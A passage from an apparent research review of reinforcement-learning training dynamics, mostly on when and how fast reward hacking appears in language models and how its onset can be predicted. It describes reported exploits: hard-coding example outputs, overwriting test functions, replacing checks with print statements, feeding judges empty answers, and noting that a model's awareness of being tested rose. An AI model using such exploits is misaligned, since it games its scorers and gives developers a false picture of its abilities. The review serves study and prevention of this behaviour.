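| 20% | 13% | 28% |
| 40% | 43% | 59% |
| 60% | 52% | 64% |
| 100% | 65% | not applicable |

The prediction after 10% of training was a 12% win rate, but the fully trained player won 65% of its games. The win rate climbed gradually, with a ratio of about 4 or 5. The exact ratio depends on the win rate before training, which the table does not include.

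Scores on single benchmarks rose less evenly than the averages. The DAPO model's score on AIME 2024 rose only from 12.5% to 15.8% between 10% and 40% of training, then reached 23.3% halfway through. That last rise could have come from the model going from never to always solving two or three of the 30 problems, or from small improvements on many of them.

Behaviour could still jump even if the weights moved at a perfectly steady rate. In the earlier one-number example, if the logit rises at constant speed from a success probability of 0.001, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 0.93 times as long as the wait to reach 10%. If the starting probability is 0.00001, it takes 0.47 times as long. A real network has many more ways to turn a small change in its weights into a large change in its behaviour.

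### How a smooth average can hide jumps

Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps and teaches a model 100 skills, one after another, with success on each skill rising steadily from 0% to 100% over ten steps. The average success rate then rises in a straight line, by 0.1 percentage points per step. It takes 100 steps to reach 10% and another 800 to reach 90%, a ratio of 8. But the last skill stays at 0% for 990 steps and then climbs to 100% in ten, so its ratio is about 0.008.

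Now suppose a second model improves on all 100 skills together, each in a straight line over the whole run. Its average is the same as the first model's. At step 500, both average 50%, but the first model has mastered 50 skills and always fails at the others, while the second succeeds half the time at every skill. Testing each skill separately 16 times would reveal the difference. The first model would have either 0 or 16 successes on every skill, while the second would have between 4 and 12 on about 98 of them.

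The sigmoid fits could arise in the same way. If the model learned every problem in a single jump, the curve for the 100,000 GPU-hour run would show how many of those jumps had already happened. Half of the jumps would occur in the first 10,900 GPU-hours and 90% in the first 39,700. The average could look the same if the model instead improved steadily on each problem.

A smooth average does make a jump on many problems at once unlikely. If 20 of the 100 skills depended on one missing idea, and the model acquired it mid-run, the average would rise by 20 points within ten steps. The long training run that Khatri and colleagues tested shows no jump of that size. A jump on fewer problems could still go unnoticed. If 20 of their 1,000 test problems went from never solved to always solved together, the average would rise by two percentage points, which is no more than their margin for comparing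 ceilings between runs.

Neither study published curves for single tasks. Khatri and colleagues plot mathematics and programming separately, but each curve is an average over many problems. Their tests could have shown progress on individual problems, since 16 attempts per problem are enough to distinguish a success rate near zero from one near 90%. They also tracked the pass rate on each training problem so that they could stop using problems the model solved at least 90% of the time.

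Cheng and colleagues examined individual questions, but only before and after training. For each of 240 questions, they collected 16 answers from a Qwen model before training and 16 after, and had a language model sort the answers by solution method. On one programming question, the starting model used three methods, while all 16 answers after training used the same one. On another, 11 of the 16 answers after training used a method that appeared in none of the starting model's answers.

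Such a complete switch on one question would barely affect a benchmark average. It isn't evidence that the switch was sudden, because the model wasn't tested in between and the method may not have been new. A method the starting model used one time in ten would be absent from all 16 answers 19% of the time.

### Agents that use tools over many turns

One might expect agents to show sharper changes than models that answer in one go, because an agent acts in a series of turns, such as searching the web or running a command and then reading the result. As in the ten-step example, small gains in the reliability of each tool call can produce a steep rise in the share of tasks the agent completes.

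*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues), from the company Prime Intellect, describes a large run that included such tasks. The model has 106 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for each token. The team fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning and tool use, then applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, programming, science, logic, web research and software engineering. In the software tasks, the agent could take up to 200 turns to fix a fault in a real code repository. Each training step used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

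Senghaas and colleagues scored the model on five benchmarks every 15 steps for about 600 steps. Scores generally rose and had not levelled off by the end. The changes were small enough to fit on chart axes that each cover only three to six percentage points. Earlier fine-tuning had taught the model much of what these benchmarks test, which left little room for a large jump.

These benchmarks test reasoning and code writing, so they do not show whether the agent's success on long tasks rose gradually. The published curves also omit the number of turns and tool calls. Those counts would be useful because an agent may start taking more turns without solving more tasks, or may solve more tasks by making fewer mistakes in the same number of turns.

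Senghaas and colleagues do show one curve for an agent task, from a separate model with 4 billion weights that they trained to check their web-research environment. They fine-tuned it on example searches for 26 steps, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 122 steps, using a binary reward. They plot the average reward and report that the model learned the task. As with the larger runs, this average covers many questions, so it doesn't show how quickly the model learned to answer any one of them.

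### Sudden falls and changes of settings

The most abrupt changes in these reports are collapses. Senghaas and colleagues compared two training methods, GSPO and CISPO, on rollouts from versions of the model up to eight updates old. With GSPO, the reward and all the other measures collapsed. Large runs often use slightly old rollouts so that the machines generating text don't have to wait for each update. Khatri and colleagues also had GSPO runs that suddenly lost performance. They could rescue a smaller model by restarting from a checkpoint, but repeated restarts did not rescue Llama-4 Scout.

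The training software can cause such a collapse without the model learning anything new. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights may calculate different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. According to Senghaas and colleagues, this mismatch can crash a run after several days. To guard against this, they ignore tokens whose two probabilities differ too much.

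A high share of rollouts hitting the length limit is sometimes a warning sign of collapse. In the runs that Khatri and colleagues describe, training usually became unstable when this share reached 10% to 15%. Their GRPO run failed in this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. In their stable 8-billion-weight runs, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, was less informative. Two runs with different batch sizes had almost the same entropy at each step, although one did much better on outside benchmarks.

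Developers' changes can also look like learning, as when DeepSeek raised the response limit for R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues found that this limit affects the whole curve. Raising it from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but lifted the estimated ceiling from 61% to 64.5%. A turn limit could affect agents similarly, because an agent that runs out of turns before submitting its work gets no reward.

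Senghaas and colleagues also adjusted the mix of subjects in INTELLECT-3's training data during the run to balance performance, removed problems that the model always solved and sorted the others by difficulty. Fixed tests are therefore a better guide than the training reward, as in the Maco-RL run. But a change in the mix could still affect scores on the five benchmarks by speeding up learning in one subject and slowing it in another. Linking a bend in the curve to its cause would require a record of when each change took place.

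### A rise known only from two numbers

Some measured changes are in behaviour other than task success. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness, or how often a model recognises that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI run. This matters when testing checkpoints, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

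The two percentages show how much the rate rose, but not whether it rose steadily or suddenly. A test halfway through training would have found about 11% if the rate climbed in a straight line, or about 2% if it jumped near the end. A rate measured from the model's written reasoning could also rise because the model became more likely to mention its suspicions, even if it had them no more often.

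## When in a run does reward hacking start, and how fast does it spread?

Reward hacking is better documented than evaluation awareness because several teams have tracked it step by step in training runs designed to allow it. When models learned to hack, hacking usually became common within the first 100 training steps. Most of these models were already hacking occasionally before reinforcement learning began. Some models hardly learned to hack at all.

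### How an exploit takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained Qwen3 models on programming problems whose prompts showed a few example tests. One problem asks how many ways a grid can be painted with three colours so that neighbouring cells differ. A model wrote a program that returned 3, 6 and 580,986 for the three example grid sizes and 0 for all others. The scorer gave half a point for code that compiled and three points for passing either the full test suite or the examples alone, so the program earned full reward without solving the problem.

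A program that copies out the example answers first turns up by chance. If it is the only one of 16 rollouts to pass, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and becomes more likely, including on other problems where the same trick works. If eight of the other 15 rollouts pass honestly, its advantage is only 0.88. Exploits are therefore reinforced most strongly on hard problems, where few honest attempts pass.

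Hacks can also make honest attempts less common. Suppose half of all rollouts hack and always pass, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. The average advantage is then 0.82 for a hack and −0.82 for an honest attempt. A correct honest answer still gets a positive advantage, but most honest attempts fail, so training reduces their overall share. If the pass rates stay the same, the training reward rises as hacks spread, while the true success rate falls.

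| Share of rollouts that hack | Rollouts that earn the reward | Problems truly solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 28% | 18% |
| 50% | 60% | 10% |
| 90% | 92% | 2% |

The model in this example is as good at honest solving in the last row as in the first. It just tries less often.

The earlier one-number model also gives a rough idea of the speed. If h is the share of rollouts that hack, and a_hack and a_honest are the rates at which the scorer accepts hacks and honest attempts, then

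dh/dt = h²(1 − h)²(a_hack − a_honest)

An exploit that starts in 0.1% of attempts and always passes takes about 1,250 time units to reach 10% if honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and about 5,000 if they pass 80% of the time. If the exploit passes less often than honest attempts, it becomes rarer.

Deng and colleagues also found that, among programs that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong solutions were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. This may be because a correctly copied list of answers always passes the examples, whereas a wrong solution passes them only sometimes.

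### What counts as the start

Studies date the onset of hacking in different ways. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a study of a small model trained against a language-model judge, requires a rise of only five percentage points in two tests in a row. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) counts a run as hacked once hacks outnumber correct answers.

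The choice of threshold matters a lot on a gradual curve. If hacking rises in a straight line from 0% to 80% over 200 steps, it passes 5% at about step 13 and 50% at step 125. The one-number curve that starts at 0.1% passes 5% after 988 time units and 50% after 1,013. Comparing when the same run crosses a low threshold and a high one would therefore help to show whether hacking spread suddenly, which a single onset at step 100 doesn't show.

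If onset is defined as the point where hacks outnumber correct answers, it also depends on how hard the problems are. Hacks have to pass 10% if the model solves 10% of the problems, but 45% if it solves 45%. The same hacking curve would therefore have an earlier onset on harder problems.

Studies also differ in what they count as a hack. Wong and colleagues classify a correct program that also overwrites the tests as only an attempted hack, while Deng and colleagues count it as a hack if its replacement tests are too lenient.

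### Hacks inherited from fine-tuning

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task that let them measure true success exactly. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both, so it can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test to always pass. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. A hidden check, used only for evaluation, compares the answer with the original problem.

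The team first applied reinforcement learning to eight instruction-tuned models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack the reward. The other six got better at the actual task.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that had not hacked on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The team kept every solution that passed the test, as a developer without a hidden check would. About 190 of the 15,599 remaining examples (1.2%) were hacks. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked, but several learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked between 80% and 90%.

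A control run linked the hacking to those examples. When the team removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout and true success reached about 78%. The examples also seem to have determined how the model cheated. The 7B model fine-tuned on the hacks almost always cheated by rewriting the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no such examples, changed the target to a number it could reach.

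Hacking stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B even after the fine-tuning, and below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In a second experiment, the team fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking started later with 5% than with the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% hacking with all three shares, although the 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original data. The share of hacks in the data therefore seems to matter more than their number. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same task with 10% hacking demonstrations and also finds that models trained with ordinary RLVR quickly learn the exploit.

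These runs are weaker evidence about suddenness because Khalifa and colleagues smoothed their hacking curves with a rolling average, which spreads a jump over as many steps as the average covers. The curves show that hacking can take over early in a run, but not whether the climb took five steps or 20.

The cheating carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a language model checked the solutions that passed the visible tests for cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of these solutions judged to be cheats rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The model cheated by hard-coding answers, whereas in training it had rewritten tests. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact figures are uncertain.

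### Hacks that begin without demonstrations

Wong and colleagues produced hacking in Qwen3-4B without demonstrating or requesting it. In the prompt for each programming problem, they mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. In every run without a countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they gave a correct answer but also overwrote the tests.

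The model probably first tried the loophole well before step 80 to 100, when Wong and colleagues describe it as discovering it. With 256 rollouts per step and a rate of 0.09%, an attempt should turn up about once every four steps from the start, or around 18 times by step 80, even if training had not yet made attempts more common. Most of the delay was probably the time training took to increase that rate.

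Correct answers that also overwrote the tests may have helped reward hacking spread. In a separate experiment, the team removed every successful hack from the training updates, but hacking still slowly rose to 0.9%. Correct answers that overwrote the test function stayed in training and became more common, so the model was still learning part of the exploit.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found that reward hacking followed a more complicated course in a similar set-up. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems for 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. Both models could rewrite the test function, although they were not prompted to.

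For roughly the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts but failed to earn the reward, because they replaced the real checks with their own and their programs failed those. Between about steps 10 and 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with print statements, which can't fail. Successful hacks dominated the rest of the run. The pattern recurred with five random seeds for each model.

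At the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% for a version trained without the loophole. The gap was proportionally much smaller on HumanEval, at 57.3% against 68.2%. Much of the collapse on LeetCode therefore seems to come from a habit tied to that kind of problem, and general programming ability seems to have suffered less.

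Wu and Tang argue that models return to hacking because they get too little reward from honest solutions. When they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama still went back to hacking. They also limited the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This second experiment is stronger evidence than the first because it varies the honest reward directly.

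They also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing output looks like. A simpler explanation is that a few rollouts used print statements from early on and became more common because they earned the reward each time. Counting those rollouts in the first 25 steps would help decide between the two explanations. The first phase also ends at the same time as a ten-step warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, so the training schedule may partly explain the timing.

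### Rare exploits and hard tasks

For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step, and secretly added reward for responses that contained a chosen word. This makes every hack easy to count, though the setup is closer to a hidden bonus than to a broken test.

In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with a different secret word in each run.

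| Secret word | Share of stories before training | Expected uses per step at the start | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that a low starting rate makes a hack slow to emerge but not impossible, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. The table suggests that it steepens instead. Each halving of the starting rate adds about three steps between "whisper" and "midnight", but about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean". This is closer to the growth equation, in which the wait lengthens in proportion as the starting rate falls. The lowest rates are also very uncertain. They match counts of one,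 two and three in 640 stories, so the starting rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

These runs also can't establish that rarity only delays hacks rather than preventing them. The forest prompt set no other requirements, so the secret word had little competition. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a task, unrelated to hacking, in which a model has to learn when to switch away from an action that usually works. In 90 runs, the model initially switched in at most 1 of 232 decisions. None of those runs learned when to switch, and training made switching even rarer. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a model that had not practised the exploits beforehand showed no sustained hacking in 300 steps.

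Prime Intellect's other runs added a competing reward for following writing rules, such as avoiding commas, and used "silver" as the secret word. The word reached half of the responses at step 38 when the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed. It took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which the model always satisfied. It took 58 steps when the reward was an average score over all the rules, which could rise gradually, and 77 steps when the average covered only seven of them. If every rollout gets the same score on the rules, only the secret word separates a better rollout from a worse one. Both very easy and very hard tasks can therefore encourage hacking, although these differences are modest and Prime Intellect does not report repeated runs.

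These runs also give the clearest measure of speed. "Silver" stayed near zero, then took about 20 steps to reach half of the responses. In the 58-step run, that implies a wait of nearly 40 steps. If the second half of the climb took about as long as the first, the whole climb lasted between 0.3 and 1 times as long as the wait. That is much faster than a straight-line rise but less abrupt than the jumps that follow plateaus of hundreds of steps. Prime Intellect also found that the variation in the hidden reward peaked almost exactly when hacking took off, as it would for any yes-or-no behaviour, because variance is highest at 50%.

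### Models that barely learned to hack

The most important contrary result comes from EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, where models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions. It tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights.

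EleutherAI measured hacking by the gap between the scores from a flawed scorer and a secure one. In the run it shows, this gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed scorer missed, so the gap overstates the true rate of hacking.

Qwen3 models can learn to hack. Wong and colleagues produced frequent hacking in the 4-billion-weight version, and Wu and Tang found final rates of 79.0% and 75.2% in the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions. EleutherAI's results may differ because it used a greater variety of exploits. In each of the other two studies, one exploit worked on every problem. EleutherAI spread 26 exploits over its problems, an average of about 29 problems for each, so success with one taught the model little about the others unless the model generalised. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models generalise poorly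 from one exploit to another. The teams also used different training settings, and nobody has yet varied only the number of exploits.

An older claim that hacking starts abruptly is also based on differences between models. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control traffic, manage a simulated epidemic, administer insulin and play an Atari game, using nine flawed rewards. They found what they called phase transitions in four of the nine cases. In one, small agents steered cars onto a motorway as intended, while larger ones stopped the cars on the slip road because that raised the average speed of the other cars.

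Each point on these curves is a separate agent, fully trained at a particular size, so the transitions show that a larger agent may hack where a smaller one does not, but not how quickly hacking starts within a run. Pan and colleagues varied the number of training steps only as an extra check in the Atari game, where the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.

Large laboratories have published little about timing, and all of it is self-reported. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a research run in which a model from the o3-mini family learned to tamper with unit tests. By the end, the model hacked about 80% of the time, compared with nearly 0% for a baseline model. According to Deng and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that hacks and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. Neither account gives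 the training step at which hacking began to rise sharply.

### A new ability or a more frequent old one?

For most of these runs, the starting rate is enough to answer the question.

| Run | Before or at the start of reinforcement learning | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Close to zero, after about 190 demonstrations | Frequency of a hack it had been shown |
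| Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 0.09%, including failed attempts | Mostly frequency |
| Wu and Tang, both main models | Many rewritten tests, most of them unsuccessful | The way of rewriting tests, and so the success rate |
| Prime Intellect, forest stories | 0.16% to 84%, depending on the word | Frequency of a word |
| OpenAI, o3-mini family | Nearly 0% in the baseline model | Unclear |

The strongest candidates for something new are the switch to print statements and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learning, without demonstrations, to change the target, but even these require little skill. A model that can write a working program can write a print statement or change a number, so it probably just learned when to do so.

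EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments more directly separate a model's ability to find exploits from its tendency to use them unprompted. The group fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B both succeeded in about 35% of cases. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen3 in fewer than 5%. A test that counted only unprompted hacks would have missed most of the exploits Qwen3 could find.

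## Can the onset of reward hacking be predicted?

If developers could forecast when reward hacking will start, they would know how long they have to repair the scorer or change the training data. Researchers have based forecasts on samples from the starting model, simulations of the run and warning signs during training. These forecasts often work for known exploits in small models, but the predicted timing can be far off when the model or training settings change.

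### Exposure

GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the scorer accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × a

Here N is the number of rollouts per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the exploit, and a is the share of those that the scorer wrongly accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

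Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with 256 rollouts per step and a second language model as the judge. The judge had to compare each answer with a reference answer, but some judges also accepted text with no answer in it, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". They studied 14 such patterns. They measured a by submitting each pattern to the judge as the answer to 471 problems, and p by sampling the starting policy, usually 4,000 times.

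Two runs with the same judge show why both factors matter. In each run, the policy started with two main exploits.

| Run | Exploit | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| A | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |
| B | Empty claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| B | Boast about "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |

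In both runs, exposure correctly predicted which exploit would be the first to increase rapidly. In run A, the fake notice was more common than the claim of proof, but the judge accepted the claim three times as often, and the claim increased first. In run B, the judge still accepted the claim most often, but the policy seldom wrote it, and the boast increased first.

The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit whose use rose sharply was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right exploit in six of those runs, and the policy's starting rate alone in two.

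A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers in all three runs, but exploited a 93.3% accurate judge in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

Exposure also helped to predict the timing. With Lyu and colleagues' five-point threshold for onset, the line fitted to the 12 runs is

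onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait, as in the growth equation. Before their onsets, these exploits had each earned between 234 and 804 rewards.

The team then recorded predictions for ten new runs before training. The predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first exploit in nine runs, and all nine onsets fell within the predicted 90% range. But the ranges were wide. For run A, the predicted onset was step 84, with a range of 45 to 158, and the actual onset was step 60. Onset came early in all six runs that started with two planted exploits, including A and B, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

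### When an accepted exploit earns too little

In the one run where exposure predicted the wrong exploit, it predicted the fake system notice. The judge accepted 30% of responses with the notice, compared with 26% of the starting policy's responses overall, so rollouts with the notice gained little advantage.

Lyu and colleagues give the same reason for the results on easy problems. None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, even though some exploits had exposures as high as 9.4. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of responses on easy problems and 19% to 23% on hard ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. A second score takes this into account:

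p × (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. This score was slightly better than exposure at separating the exploits that took off from those that didn't. The easy and hard problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

Prime Intellect's experiments, by contrast, produced hacking on very easy tasks, probably because the bonus for the secret word still added to the reward when every rollout had completed the task. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, an exploit replaced the answer and earned no more reward than a correct answer would have.

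Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit takes off. In one run, "{" took off at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and the second had replaced the first by step 300. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, and the acceptance rate mattered more once most rollouts were already exploits. Fixing one flaw may not delay reward hacking by much. In two runs, the team made the scorer reject the exploit that had come first, and another exploit took off only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

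The biggest limitation is that the team had to plant the exploits. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy matched any of the 14 patterns, and even if a judge had accepted them all, the exposure would have been below 0.03. The team therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, replacing about a quarter of them with exploits for the main runs and 3% to 3.8% for the two-exploit runs. The experiments show which of several available exploits appears first, but not how a model acquires them.

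### Simulating the run

Deng and colleagues try to predict the onset of reward hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights in 325 runs, varying the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner, and the same starting model reached it at very different steps under different training recipes.

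Their simulator, SimHack, predicts the onset for a recipe without training the model on it. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. In each simulated step, it draws rollouts for the scheduled problems, calculates their advantages and updates the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the batch. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

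Δ_new = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb

Here Δ is how far training has shifted a problem's log-odds of a correct answer or a hack, and η follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the existing shift, while b adds a new one. Both depend on the rollouts just drawn, and SimHack learns this dependence from real runs. Because the draws are random, repeated simulations give a range of possible onsets.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe, and used it to predict the median onset for the larger model under eight recipes. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. When they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others, the error was 23.5%. A simulation can be more accurate than real runs because the median of five runs depends heavily on luck, while SimHack produced 100 simulated runs per recipe.

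For one recipe with a lower learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because hacking never reached 50% in those runs, in which case Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's error is still lower, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method. But the two methods were about equally good at predicting the step by which the earliest fifth of runs would reach the onset. A developer who can afford only one run may care more about the risk of an early onset than about the median.

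SimHack saves the most compute when a team is comparing many recipes. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. Deng and colleagues also sampled the starting model 1,024 times on each of 992 problems, which is about a million attempts, while an average run of the larger model generates only about 50,000. The sampling needs no weight updates and has to be done only once per starting model, but they do not report how much compute it used.

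The researchers also used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. They designed several orderings by hand, kept the four that looked best in simulation and trained real models with them. On average, reward hacking began 96.6% later than with four standard orderings, and accuracy before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

Part of that delay may come from weak comparisons, because one standard ordering put the most hackable problems first and another put the easiest first. Deng and colleagues report no real training runs of the hand-made orderings that SimHack rejected, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the simulator and how much from the people who designed the orderings.

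### Why the starting rate doesn't fix the onset

The finding that a higher starting rate doesn't always mean an earlier onset is compatible with the results on exposure. Exploits within one run share the same policy, problems, learning rate and number of rollouts. Only their starting rates and acceptance rates differ, so these are enough to rank them. Separate runs can also differ in all the other factors.

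Suppose two models can use an exploit that always passes. Model A uses it in 0.2% of rollouts and solves 20% of the problems honestly. Model B uses it in 0.4% and solves 70% honestly. In the growth equation, the time until hacking takes off is inversely proportional to the exploit's starting rate times the gap between its pass rate and that of honest attempts. That product is 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016 for model A and 0.004 × 0.3 = 0.0012 for model B, so hacking takes off sooner in model A, even though it initially uses the exploit half as often.

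Lyu and colleagues' timing formula predicts onset far too late when applied to other teams' runs. For Wong and colleagues' model, the starting rate of 0.09% gives an exposure of at most 0.23 and a predicted onset at about step 1,280, but hacks outnumbered correct answers by about step 100. In Prime Intellect's run, the secret word "Tuesday" had an exposure of about 0.2, which gives a predicted onset near step 1,480, but the word appeared in almost half of the stories by step 100. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, which probably explains part of the difference.

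Instructions in the prompt can change the timing too. When Prime Intellect told its 1-billion-weight model not to write about metals, use of the secret word "silver" rose sharply at step 41 instead of step 64. The instruction may have made metal-related words more likely. The same instruction moved the onset from step 66 to step 53 in a 3-billion-weight model, but each of these figures comes from a single run.

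The onset may also depend on whether the exploit tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus for a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions. From the first 60 steps of each run, they calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

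| Task | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |

Hacking started later when the odds ratio was lower. This makes sense because ordinary training on the task would also reinforce a feature that tends to accompany good answers. But six runs are too few to separate this effect from differences in starting rate. In two further runs, hacking never took off. Wang and colleagues suspect the rewarded features were too rare.

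### Warning signs during training

During a run, developers can look for signs that the model has begun to learn the scorer's flaws. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, call this PRIME. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with tests that it could cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting before a test failed, or tampering with the test configuration.

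At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model programs that passed the flawed tests but failed a complete set of tests. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of these programs for which all three answers scored at least 4.

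| Sign | Approximate step |
|---|---|
| Assesses whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Predicts whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Explains how the exploit works | 103 |
| PRIME score reaches 35% | 124 |
| Hacking reaches 25% in two tests in a row | 164 |

The PRIME score gave about 40 steps' warning. Beigi and colleagues also used 200 checkpoints from before the onset to test whether the score helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Among checkpoints where the model hacked less than 5% of the time, the hacking rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low PRIME scores and 37% for those with high scores. A behavioural test at those checkpoints would have found little hacking in either group.

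The 40-step lead depends on the two thresholds, and Beigi and colleagues call the 35% threshold descriptive, not a fixed alarm level. They also found the same three kinds of understanding in the model's internal activations a few steps earlier than in its answers. But they worked out what to look for in the activations from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become common. A team monitoring its first run would not have that checkpoint yet.

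A high score also doesn't mean the model will hack under every scorer. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training with the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, while the PRIME score stayed at about 73%. After 80 steps, they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking passed 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The score may therefore indicate how quickly a model could start hacking if its scorer had a flaw, but a team would still need to know whether the scorer has one.

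### Estimating exploits while they are rare

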